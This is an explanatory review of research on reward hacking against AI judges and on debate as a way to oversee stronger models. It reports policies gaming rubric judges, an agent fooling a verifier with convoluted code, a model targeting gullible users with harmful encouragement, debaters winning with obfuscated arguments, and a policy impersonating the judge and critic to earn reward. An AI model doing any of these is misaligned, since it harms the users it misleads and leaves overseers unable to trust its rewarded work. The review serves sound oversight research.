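The planted errors are cruder than most mistakes a judge makes when grading a long answer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the natural errors of AI judges that marked medical and scientific answers against lists of criteria. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria for which an answer had just started to receive credit, and counted the credit as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it.

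With a weak judge, the share of new credit that was wrong rose from 39 to 65 percent on medical questions and from 63 to 75 percent on scientific ones. With a strong judge, it stayed between 15 and 28 percent, with no upward trend. On the medical questions, policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters exploited the weak judge much as the 7-billion-parameter policy did.

The judge's errors fell into three groups of similar size. It gave full credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, credited a point the answer never made, or accepted something on the right topic in place of the specific claim. A hurried person might make any of these mistakes. The mix hardly changed during training, as the policy gained more credit through the same kinds of error and did not shift towards one that judges found especially hard to catch.

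Even after training with the strong judge, models that rated answers without the list of criteria preferred the original policy's answers. The trained policy's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that longer answers with more claims tended to receive lower overall ratings. But the criteria mostly rewarded answers for including things, so training would encourage longer answers even if length never hid a mistake.

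### Complex code that overwhelmed a judge

The closest observed case of complexity itself causing a judge to fail comes from *Gaia2*, a paper from Meta (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026). It describes a benchmark in which AI agents do tasks in a simulated smartphone, such as sending messages and updating a calendar. An automatic verifier compares the agent's actions with those in a human-written solution. It checks details such as an email's identification number exactly, and uses an AI judge for flexible content such as the text of a message.

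The researchers used an early version of this verifier as the reward for reinforcement learning. In search tasks, the agent looks something up and sends the user the answer, so the reward depended heavily on how the judge read one message. The agent learned to fill these messages with increasingly complex code. In one example, the user asked which contact appeared in the most calendar events. The agent said it had found the answer, but wrote convoluted nested conditions where the name should have been. The judge passed the message even though it contained no useful information.

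Froger and colleagues say that the code overwhelmed the judge. The code became more complex during training, which supports this, because simple code would presumably have been enough if the judge approved of anything that looked like code. But the second explanation is hard to rule out, because the message in the example was full of curly brackets, and several judges in Lyu and colleagues' experiment accepted a single curly bracket as a correct answer. Someone could separate the two explanations by giving the judge simple and complex code that contain the same symbols and no answer.

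The researchers added a general check on the style of the agent's writing, which prevented reward hacking in their later experiments. The check closed off one way of confusing the judge without requiring the judge to understand complicated code. *ARE* (2025), an earlier report on the software behind the benchmark, describes the same episode and the same fix. Neither account reports how often the exploit worked or how many training runs it appeared in, so the episode shows only that such an exploit is possible.

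On 450 hand-labelled attempts, 99 percent of those the finished verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53 percent for an AI judge given all the criteria at once. However, these attempts came from agents doing the benchmark's tasks, and a policy trained against the verifier might produce stranger ones.

### Learning which users to mislead

A weakness that only a few judges share has low exposure on average, but a policy can exploit it if it can tell which judges have it. Williams and colleagues ran simulations in which 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model saw notes from earlier conversations that hinted at each user's character.

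The researchers illustrated the result with two versions of a chef named Mateo, who had shouted at a colleague and snapped at his wife. Both sent the same message asking for help. When the notes described him as independent, the model praised his courage in admitting the harm and suggested exploring its causes. When they described him as gullible, it blamed his staff and family for being weak and told him to assert his dominance.

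A hypothetical example shows how a model can raise its approval rate by targeting gullible users. Suppose 2 percent of users are gullible. Good advice wins approval from 80 percent of ordinary users and 50 percent of gullible ones, while harmful encouragement wins approval from 10 percent of ordinary users and 90 percent of gullible ones. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 79.4 percent approval, and one that encourages everyone averages 11.6 percent. A model that encourages only the gullible users and gives everyone else good advice averages 80.2 percent. Compared with giving everyone good advice, this raises approval by less than one percentage point overall, but by 40 points among the users it harms. Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the model before and after this training.

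In follow-up simulations, half the users were gullible, and it was less obvious which ones. The model could learn to target them using arbitrary traits, small differences in their first messages, or their responses in an earlier turn, though it was sometimes worse at telling them apart from other users.

In a version where every user rewarded harmful behaviour, a safety-trained model that had almost always behaved well became harmful within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues suggest that the training method was good at picking up small changes that users liked. A slightly more indulgent reply can earn slightly more approval, and the next round can build on it. The "{" exploit has no such intermediate steps. A model may also learn gradually to produce work that is hard to judge, since its answers can become a little longer or less clear each time, so the rarity of such work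 at the start would offer less protection.

### Would people have the same weaknesses?

AI models or automatic checkers gave all the verdicts in these experiments, including those of the simulated users. With human evaluators, too, training should be unable to reinforce an answer that the policy never gives or that the evaluator never approves. But people may have very different weaknesses. Most people would notice, for example, that "{" is not a number and that jumbled code doesn't name a contact.

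An AI judge can also repeat the same mistake thousands of times. A single run in the experiment by Lyu and colleagues used 76,800 verdicts, and exploits took hundreds of rewards to become established. People rarely give that many verdicts directly, and an evaluator who kept seeing the same odd answer would probably become suspicious. But in RLHF, a reward model that has learned one of their mistakes can keep rewarding answers that exploit it long after a person would have noticed.

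Williams and colleagues point out that a model could sometimes target paid annotators too. Some annotators hold the conversation themselves before rating it, and what they write could show the model how to win their approval.

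## Can a debater win by making an argument too hard to check?

In the training methods described so far, the evaluator has to find a model's mistakes alone. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed adding a second model that is rewarded for pointing out the first model's mistakes. The two models answer a question and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. The debate is zero-sum. The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

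### How one flaw can settle a large question

Suppose two debaters are advising a judge on where to go on holiday. One suggests Alaska and the other suggests Bali. The judge prefers Bali because it is warmer, until the first debater points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. The second debater replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. Each reply addresses only the point just made, so the debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both debaters choose their strongest replies, the result is evidence about the whole tree.

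Counting prime numbers shows how much work debate can save the judge. Suppose a dishonest debater gives the wrong number of primes below a million. The rules require them to split that number into a count for the lower half of the range and a count for the upper half. At least one of these counts must also be wrong, and the opponent says which. The debater then splits that count in the same way, and so on. After about 20 rounds, only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. A range a thousand times as large would need only about 10 more rounds.

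Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory and unlimited time. They also ran a small experiment in which two programs competed to sway an image classifier given only six pixels of a handwritten digit. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent.

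In the proof, the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the opponent always knows which half of the range contains the wrong count. Real debaters may know that an answer is wrong without being able to find the mistake.

### Debates between people

A team at OpenAI tested the idea in 2019 with people as debaters and judges. *Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes how experts debated tricky physics questions before judges who knew less. One question was whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble inside it melts. One expert honestly defended the right answer and the other defended a wrong one. The team wanted judges to be right more than 90 percent of the time after at most 10 minutes.

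The early debates were unreliable even when smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and changed the subject, so the team made the debaters examine one claim at a time. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous terms such as "the iceberg's displacement", which might or might not include the effect of the air inside the ice. In response, the team added a form of cross-examination in which a debater can question a copy of the opponent that has not seen how the debate continued. If the copy defines a term differently from the opponent, the judge sees the inconsistency. When the debaters are human, a teammate can play the copy.

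A dishonest debater could still succeed by making an argument too large for either side to understand, because the rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent could not point to a flaw in it.

### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano named this the obfuscated argument problem in the 2020 post *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument contains a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find. The dishonest debater doesn't have to hide the flaw, or even know where it is.

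They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater has to defend a false claim, F. They pick a statement A that has about a 50 percent chance of being true, and that neither side can settle. They then argue:

1. A is true.
2. If A is true, then F is true.

If A is false, step 1 is wrong. If A is true, step 2 is wrong, because it leads from a true statement to a false one. Exactly one step is therefore wrong, but nobody knows which. The debater can defend step 1 in the same way, using another uncertain statement, B:

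- If B is true, then A is true.
- If B's truth would make A true, then A is true.

Splitting step 2 in the same way gives four steps in all, and exactly one is false. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 steps, and still only one is false.

An honest opponent knows that F is false but has to name a faulty step, and can only guess, with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. If the guess is wrong, the judge finds nothing wrong with the step and declares the dishonest debater the winner. If a win is worth 1 point and a loss −1, the dishonest debater averages about 0.998 points. Even an opponent who could have 100 steps checked would find the flaw less than 10 percent of the time. Checking every step would always reveal the flaw, but then the debate would save the judge no work.

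The opponent could instead truthfully say that each step is very probably right but one of them must be wrong. But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is entirely correct. In both cases the judge sees a complicated argument that one side defends and the other disputes, and almost any step the judge checks will be fine. The judge must therefore either trust such arguments and accept false claims, or distrust them and reject true ones.

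Someone can be sure a conclusion is false without being able to find the mistake in the argument for it. For example, a quick test can show that a large number is not prime without revealing its factors. A dishonest debater can still insist that the number is prime by dividing the possible factors into ranges and claiming that each range contains none. To identify a false claim, the opponent would have to find a factor, and the security of RSA encryption depends on this being infeasible. More generally, experts often know things through experience and intuition, which may not help them find the mistake in an argument that someone else has built in unfamiliar steps.

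Barnes and Christiano don't expect the prime number example to cause trouble in practice, because the honest debater could explain to the judge that finding factors is much harder than running the test. They were more worried by the physics debates. For every physics question they studied, they believed they could build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. Their method was to choose subclaims that an honest expert might plausibly make, but that had about a 50 percent chance of being true if the answer was wrong. The honest arguments were also long. Two had about 30 steps each when less than half written out, and the judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater on a single step.

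The researchers had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Barnes has since said that the recipe may not work for every claim, and that the honest debaters might have done better with several independent lines of evidence. The dishonest debaters were people told to defend wrong answers, so their success shows that obfuscation can win under these rules, but not that a model would discover it in training.

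### Arguments that are quick to make and slow to answer

A debater can also win by using up the judge's patience. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) studies a simplified debate in which each argument reveals one true fact about the world and the judge can take in only a limited number of facts. The judge draws the right conclusion from each fact but ignores that the debaters may have chosen which facts to reveal.

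Some facts seem to refute a case until several other facts explain them away. In an invented example, each side can make ten arguments, and the honest debater needs six to establish the answer. The dishonest debater mentions a problem that takes five arguments to resolve. The honest debater now needs eleven, so the debate ends before they can finish, even though they knew exactly what to say and nobody lied.

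More time would help against stalling. Kovařík and Carey prove that the debates they model favour the truth if each side can make at least as many arguments as there are relevant facts. With even one argument fewer, the result can be completely wrong. More time is less useful against an obfuscated argument, because the honest debater still doesn't know which step to attack.

One simple proposed test for a failing debate is to reverse the speaking order. If this greatly changes how well each debater does, the result is probably not a reliable guide to the truth. The order made no difference in a special case where each fact was independent evidence about the answer, because the judge could add up the evidence on each side and no single late fact could overturn everything before it.

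### Prover-estimator debate

The honest opponent loses to an obfuscated argument because the rules require it to locate the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) drops this requirement. One model, the prover, makes and defends a claim. The other, the estimator, only has to estimate how likely each part of the argument is to be true.

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives the probability that the answer is yes. The prover earns a small reward, which is larger on average the more the estimator agrees with its answer.
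2. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator assigns probabilities to the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. The program works out what these probabilities imply for the current claim and compares the result with the estimator's earlier figure. If they differ, the prover gains in proportion to the difference if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses the same amount if it was wrong.
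5. The prover picks one subclaim to debate next, and the process returns to step 2.
6. In the last round, a human judges the remaining claim directly.

The prover's payoff in the last round is

direction × (truth − estimate)

where direction is 1 if the prover said the estimate was too low, −1 if it said too high and 0 if it said about right. Truth is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains. Later rounds carry more weight, so the human's verdict counts most.

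Suppose again that a prover splits a false claim into four steps, exactly one of which is wrong. The estimator correctly rates the claim as false but can't find the faulty step. It can therefore report that exactly one step is wrong and that each is equally likely to be the wrong one, which gives each step a 75 percent chance of being true. This is consistent with its earlier judgment that the whole claim is false, so the prover gains nothing from the comparison in step 4.

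Suppose the prover then picks a step and says that 75 percent is too low. The step is true three times out of four, and the prover gains 0.25. Otherwise it loses 0.75. On average it gets

0.75 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.75 = 0

A prover who says that 75 percent is too high also scores zero on average. To score higher, the prover would have to know more than the estimator about which steps are true, but nobody can locate the flaw in an obfuscated argument.

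A prover who knew which step was faulty could pick it, say that the estimate was too high and gain 0.75. The estimator therefore needs access to whatever the prover knows. In the discussion under *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), a less technical account, Irving says that the estimator should have this access if the two are similar models and it can see the prover's reasoning or context. The estimator would not have it if the prover were a much stronger model.

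Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy the prover adopts, some estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average gains close to zero without using vastly more computation. But their bound on the estimator's computation grows about eightfold with each extra subclaim per round, so the prover can introduce only a few at a time. The proof also constructs the estimator using the true answers, which would take an impossible amount of computation to obtain. It therefore shows that a good estimator exists, but not that training would find it.

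### The stability assumption

These rules let a dishonest estimator undermine a true claim by slightly doubting every part of it. To prevent this, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the prover's argument to be stable, meaning that if the probability of each subclaim is off by at most ε, the probability of the conclusion is off by at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a number the designers choose in advance. The smaller ρ is, the less the argument depends on any small part of the evidence.

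The paper's example of a stable argument is the claim that most studies find a drug effective, where two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to remove that majority, so ρ is 4. By contrast, a chain of 100 steps that must all be correct has a ρ of 100. Even if each step has only a 1 percent chance of being wrong, the argument could fail every time, because exactly one of the 100 steps might be wrong each time.

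If the designers set the rewards for ρ = 4 and there is one round of splitting before the human's verdict, an honest prover earns 1/16 of a point against an honest estimator.

- *The chain of 100 steps.* The prover makes a true claim, but the estimator says it is false and gives each step a 99 percent chance of being true, on the grounds that exactly one is wrong. Its probabilities are consistent, so the prover gains nothing until the last round. There it can say that 99 percent is too low for some step, which earns it 0.01. The estimator has done better by lying.
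- *The studies of the drug.* To deny the majority consistently, the estimator has to give each favourable study about a 25 percent chance of being wrong. The prover picks a sound one, says that 75 percent is too low and earns 0.25. The estimator has done much worse by lying.

Mathematical proofs usually violate the assumption, because one bad step can invalidate the conclusion. An argument that a program is safe because each of its hundred functions is safe would violate it too. For code, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that the prover supply many tests, so that the argument still holds if any one of them is in doubt. For mathematical subclaims, they suggest proofs that a computer can check.

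A true claim is protected from rejection if the argument for it is stable. If the argument is unstable, a dishonest prover still can't win through obfuscation, but an honest one may lose too. The protocol therefore lowers the false positive rate but produces more false negatives.

Barnes thinks this leaves the original problem largely unsolved. Commenting on the 2025 account, she praises the mathematics but says the protocol doesn't solve the examples in the 2020 post, which asked how to tell long honest arguments from obfuscated ones. A judge could always have avoided being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She was responding to an earlier definition of stability, which the researchers replaced after finding an error in their main theorem, but her objection to ruling out long chains of necessary steps applies to the new definition too. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*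 (2026), which presents another debate protocol, also describes the prover-estimator version as avoiding obfuscation only where sufficiently stable arguments exist.

How often stable arguments exist is an open question. Brown-Cohen and Irving report that one is always possible when enough independent evidence supports a claim. But a judge would have to know that the evidence is independent, because ten studies that rely on the same faulty data are no better than one.

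The protocol also assumes that the human's verdict in the last round is sound. One commenter asked what would happen if people tended to believe claims with a positive tone. The prover writes the subclaims and chooses which one reaches the human, so it could exploit this tendency even if every subclaim were short and simple. Irving agreed that systematic human error is a serious problem that debate alone may not fix.

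### A first attempt to train it

*When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) trained language models on a version of this protocol. The prover and the estimator both began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They debated answers to questions about long passages from QuALITY, the dataset Wen and colleagues had used. Stronger language models checked the claims in place of the human.

The estimator was trained to minimize its Brier score, the squared difference between its probability and the truth. Always answering 50 percent gives a score of 0.25. The prover was rewarded for exposing the estimator's errors and for reaching correct answers, and penalized for moving too far from its original behaviour.

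Neither the prover nor the estimator learned much. The estimator's accuracy fluctuated around 60 percent, and its Brier score stayed erratic. The prover's reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour hardly changed. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the claim they were supposed to support. The estimator gave probabilities near 50 percent throughout, even though it had access to the passage.

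Guan and Hou conclude that the models fell into degenerate strategies, either exploiting the estimator's weaknesses or making uninformative moves. The measurements fit uninformative moves better. A prover that had learned to exploit the estimator should have earned more reward as training went on, but this prover's reward stayed close to its starting level.

They also argue that the failure is structural and not just a result of the models' size. The experiment can't establish this, because the theorem assumes that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly and break the question into a stable argument, and these models could do neither. The prover also had little chance to learn. It updated once every five iterations, so it got only about 20 updates in a run of 100. The model that learned to answer mathematics problems with "{" trained for 300 steps. The eight-billion-parameter version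 ran for 120 iterations, which took four days.

The result illustrates a gap in the proof, which shows that a good estimator exists but not how to train one. Guan and Hou's estimator learned little even though the stronger models told it which subclaims were true, an advantage it would lack in real use. But the behavior of a model that can barely follow the passage is weak evidence of how today's far more capable models would behave with the same incentives.

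The experiment also provides almost no evidence about obfuscation. Guan and Hou kept the debates short, planted no hidden flaws and didn't measure whether the prover's arguments became harder to check. They propose making the final checks reliable and training the estimator alone until its probabilities are accurate before testing the protocol on long arguments with hidden flaws.

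## What happens when models are trained to debate before a weaker judge?

Guan and Hou's models learned too little to show how training changes a debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a far stronger model at Google DeepMind. In their debates, one player solves a problem, the other criticises the solution, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is correct. Unlike prover-estimator debate, this method doesn't split claims into subclaims.

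### Alice, Bob and the judge

The two players, Alice and Bob, are the same policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, with different instructions. Alice receives a competition mathematics problem and writes a solution that ends in a final answer. Bob then writes a critique of the solution. Both can reason privately first, but the judge sees only what they choose to present.

The judge is a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which doesn't know the correct answer. It judges each debate eight times independently. If six of the eight verdicts favour Alice, Alice earns 0.75 points and Bob earns 0.25. Training updates the policy in both roles and leaves the judge unchanged.

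On its own, the judge solved about 67 percent of the held-out problems. The policy started slightly below this level and soon passed it, so a weaker model was supervising a stronger one for most of the training.

Kenton and colleagues compared debate with two kinds of training in which Alice worked alone. In one, the same judge as in debate decided the reward. In the other, Alice earned a point only if the final answer matched the answer key, which shows roughly how well the policy could do with a perfect judge.

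### Measuring the judge

A judge's accuracy can be misleading when most answers are correct, because a judge who accepts everything will usually be right. Kenton and colleagues therefore used the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of correct answers the judge accepts, TN the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN the number of correct answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

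Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct, and the judge accepts 63 of them and 9 of the 30 wrong ones. It is right 84 percent of the time, and its MCC is 0.61. If it becomes more lenient and accepts 68 of the correct answers and 24 of the wrong ones, it is still right 74 percent of the time, but its MCC falls to 0.29. Kenton and colleagues treat a falling MCC during training as the sign of reward hacking.

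### What the critic changed

When Alice trained alone with the judge, reward kept rising. Accuracy rose at first and then fell, and the judge's MCC declined steadily. With Bob in the game, the MCC held up for much longer, and accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling.

Peak accuracy on the held-out problems was 72.6 percent for Alice alone, 74.7 percent with debate and 77.3 percent with the answer key. Debate therefore recovered about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on true answers.

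The fall in accuracy after the peak matters more than the two-point difference. Developers need a judge when they have no answer key, and without an answer key they can't see when accuracy begins to fall, so they don't know when to stop training. The rising reward can make them think training is still going well.

Alice's tricks in the solo runs were obvious. The judge's instructions described a debate with Bob even though Bob was absent, and Alice began writing comments in the voice of Bob or the judge. About 90 percent of solutions contained such comments by 30 percent of the way through training. Alice also used authoritative language, skipped steps and sometimes declared the problem flawed. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

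One problem was to count the possible orders in which a secretary could type the letters left after lunch, given that letter 8 of 9 was already done. Alice wrongly assumed that letter 9 would always come first and got 128, when the correct count is 704. The solution then included an imaginary Bob who could find no flaws and an imaginary judge who found the logic clean, and the real judge accepted it.

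These tricks rely more on persuasion than on complexity, although a skipped step is also harder to check than one written out. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, identifies a similar problem when models train on their own verdicts. This training assumes that a model's verdict on an answer it is shown depends on whether the answer is correct, and Zhou argues that this assumption fails.

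With Bob present, Alice did not develop the same habit of inventing verdicts, but still took shortcuts. In one debate, Alice found the minimum of an expression by assuming that a quantity could reach its lower bound. Bob explained in a few sentences that it could not, and the judge checked the algebra and ruled against Alice. In another, Bob objected to how a correct solution handled a special case, and the judge worked through the objection and dismissed it.

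### How strong is the result?

The comparison is between three pooled solo runs, which differed only in their random seeds, and four pooled debate runs, which used different word limits or instructions. There was only one training run with the answer key. Kenton and colleagues calculate a 99.87 percent probability that debate had the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They also used the same answers to find each run's peak and to report its accuracy, so the optimizer's curse probably inflates all of the peaks slightly.

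The debate runs also learned more slowly, which is a more serious complication. The researchers cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. Slower learning could delay reward hacking even if Bob's critiques were useless.

Other changes to the judging did not help. When the judge compared two solutions and picked the better one, Alice learned to exploit it faster. When Alice had to write short numbered steps, which should have made checking easier, accuracy peaked lower and fell faster. Kenton and colleagues suspect the format took effort away from the mathematics.

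Reward earned from the judge also carried over to new problems better than reward earned from the answer key. This may be because a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while mathematical skills are more specific. If so, a policy could learn an exploit from a few problems and use it widely.

### Weaker judges and rebuttals

Kenton and colleagues tested how much debate depends on the judge's ability by turning off the judge's private reasoning and limiting its verdicts to fewer than 50 words. They then compared three games: Alice alone, Alice followed by Bob, and a longer version in which Alice could reply to Bob.

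The weakened judge was least robust when Alice argued alone and most robust when Alice could reply, and accuracy followed the same order. With the reply, accuracy was nearly as high as in the ordinary two-turn debate before the stronger judge. In early tests with the stronger judge, the extra turn made no difference because that judge already performed adequately without it.

The arguments got worse. Before the weakened judge, Bob invented quotations and falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, while Alice replied with accusations and capital letters. The judge still reached better verdicts and paid more attention to the mathematics when it saw Alice's reply, possibly because she could point out invented quotations, which take little skill to check once someone has mentioned them.

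Rewards also overrode the instructions given to the players. The standard instructions told Bob to confirm a correct solution and not to mislead the judge. Bob often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, and he behaved the same way when told to argue against Alice whether or not she was right. In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong but convincing answers. She also stopped following this instruction during training and reached roughly the usual peak accuracy, apparently because solving the problem was an easier way to win.

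### Why critics needed a word limit

In the first experiments, Bob's critiques had no length limit. They grew much longer, and Bob soon won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long critiques. In a shorter account with the same title, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy would then collapse. The published runs avoided this by penalising critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce a critic that exploits the judge unless developers restrict the players.

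Bob has an advantage because he moves second. Alice has to write a solution that will survive any objection, while Bob can read it and choose the objection most likely to work. He doesn't need to find a real mistake if the judge will accept a complaint about ambiguous wording.

Developers can tolerate some of this because they plan to keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Brown-Cohen and Kenton compare Bob to a lawyer who argues a client's case whether or not the client is guilty, and they accept that Bob may lie if that leads to better answers from Alice. But they were disappointed by the transcripts, in which Bob used bold type and capital letters and insisted that Alice had made a catastrophic error.

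The word limit also has a drawback, since Bob may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake, while Alice's solution has no such limit. Alice could then gain by making mistakes that take a long time to explain, much as a debater in Kovařík and Carey's model can win with a point that takes many arguments to answer. The researchers didn't report Alice doing this, but they measured accuracy and the judge's verdicts, not how easy the solutions were to check.

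A critic may also struggle to make the judge accept the truth. In a side experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train Bob, the critic. He learned to classify Alice's solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. Either the judge was hard to persuade or its verdicts were too erratic for Bob to learn from.

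### When the judge rejects correct answers

Another team, working at about the same time, found that solutions improved while the judge got worse. Copies of the open model Qwen3-30B-A3B debated competition problems from the MATH dataset, and the weaker of the two judges was Llama 3.1 8B. In the longest version, the proposer gave a solution, the critic attacked it, the proposer replied, and the critic responded last.

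The proposer's solutions became more accurate throughout training. When the judge was weaker, accuracy rose further with a critic than without one. But after about 50 training steps in the longest debates, the judge's verdicts became much less reliable, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to attack everything in harsh, emotive language. Sometimes it agreed that a solution seemed correct, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

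Solutions improved even while the judge was rejecting correct ones, probably because it still accepted correct answers more often than wrong ones, so training favored correct answers even if many went unrewarded.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the contrast with their own results partly to problem difficulty. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH problems, which they think is why the other team restricted the model's reasoning to 768 tokens. Kenton and colleagues' policy still had a lot to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions.

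The critic's last word can't fully explain the contrast, because Bob also spoke last in the main DeepMind experiment. The 150-word limit and the stronger judge probably mattered as well. The solo runs also differed, since the other team's proposer kept improving without a critic and there was no collapse for debate to prevent. That team's published curves come from a single random seed, and nobody has changed these conditions one at a time to find out which matters most.

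### Does the critic have to be trained?

The research group Arcadia Alignment studied debate without training any models. It used best-of-n sampling, which picks the highest-scoring of several answers, as a low-compute substitute for reinforcement learning. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, and in some tests 20 replies to each critique. A weaker open model acted as the judge and estimated the chance that the solution was correct.

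This makes it possible to strengthen one player at a time. In a made-up example, the judge gives solution A an average score of 0.8 after reading ordinary critiques, but only 0.4 after the most damaging one. Solution B averages 0.7 and never drops below 0.6. A proposer facing an ordinary critic would choose A, and one facing the strongest critic would choose B. If surviving strong criticism is a sign of correctness, selecting the strongest critiques should lead to more accurate solutions.

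The group tried this on 28 questions on programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. On programming, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing and less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this and also reduced the problem on the proofs. Because the group trained no models, a lower learning rate can't explain the benefit, which makes the DeepMind result more credible.

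But choosing the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference compared with simply telling a critic to criticise. Letting the proposer reply helped on programming and puzzles but reduced accuracy on the proofs, where giving the proposer more time to think worked better than debate.

This seems to conflict with the DeepMind experiments, where early tests with a fixed critic did no better than having no critic, and Kenton and colleagues concluded that Bob had to train alongside Alice. The two findings may be compatible, because a policy that trains for many steps can learn what a fixed critic tends to miss and exploit this on every problem. Selecting among answers that a model already produces doesn't train it to do this. Arcadia Alignment also warns that its estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics. Its critics had no private reasoning, so they often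 raised several false objections before finding a real one.

### When a critic helps the judge

A critic can help only if it gives the judge new information. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this with five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge. The critic could agree with the proposed answer, and the study did not train any of the models.

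Macro-F1, the measure used to score the judges, averages how well a judge identifies correct answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. One judge agreed with every solution when it heard only from the proposer. It was right 60.8 percent of the time, but its macro-F1 was 0.378.

Debate raised macro-F1 by 7 to 16 points for three of the five pairs and made no difference for the other two, compared with the judge hearing only the proposer. In those three pairs, the false positive rate fell by 7.3 to 10 points, while the false negative rate hardly changed. A critic could, for example, give the judge a test input on which a program failed.

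The successful pairs were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In one unsuccessful pair, the judge checked the solution in 67 to 82 percent of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16 to 31 percent with one. With a critic, it mostly summarised the two sides. Replies after the first critique added almost nothing.

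In *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems and found that debate helped in five of eight cases. One of these benefits depends on the comparison, because debate only undid the harm done by one-sided persuasion. On mathematics, the smaller gpt-oss judge scored 0.746 with debate and 0.682 after hearing the proposer argue at length, but 0.750 when it saw only the solution.

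The update also suggests that judges may defer to the critic more than they check its claims. For the strongest Qwen pair, the judge's recall, the share of cases it identified correctly, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Questions that mislead a critic are probably harder for the judge too, which may explain part of the drop. Still, Elasky and colleagues conclude that much of debate's benefit probably comes from judges rubber-stamping a more capable critic.

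A judge can trust a critic who is trying to be accurate. In the DeepMind game, Bob earned nothing by agreeing with Alice, so a judge who trusted him would reject every correct solution he attacked. One commenter on the update objected that a critic who is free to agree is more like a grading assistant than an opponent.

### Do people judge debates better than models do?

AI models judged all of these debates. In October 2026, Carro, Mester and colleagues compared AI judges with human judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about little-known scientific and technological developments, one true and one false in each pair. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the opposing statements over three rounds, with up to 100 words per turn.

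The study divided 507 people among five versions of the experiment. Each person picked a statement, read one debate or talked to a single adviser, and then chose again. About half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

| Judge and format | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
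| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People who read a debate improved by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.028). The single adviser, who argued for the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others, didn't help. However, the debate group began about ten points below the adviser group, so some of its gain may have been a return to the average. Afterwards the two groups were about nine points apart, and more than 40 percent of debate readers still chose the false statement.

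Combining several people's verdicts worked better. Group votes weighted by confidence were right 65.3 percent of the time after members read a debate, up from 45.8 percent before. Discussing the debate with one another did not improve accuracy. People who were at least 85 percent confident afterwards were right 75 percent of the time, but they made up only about 28 percent of the judges.

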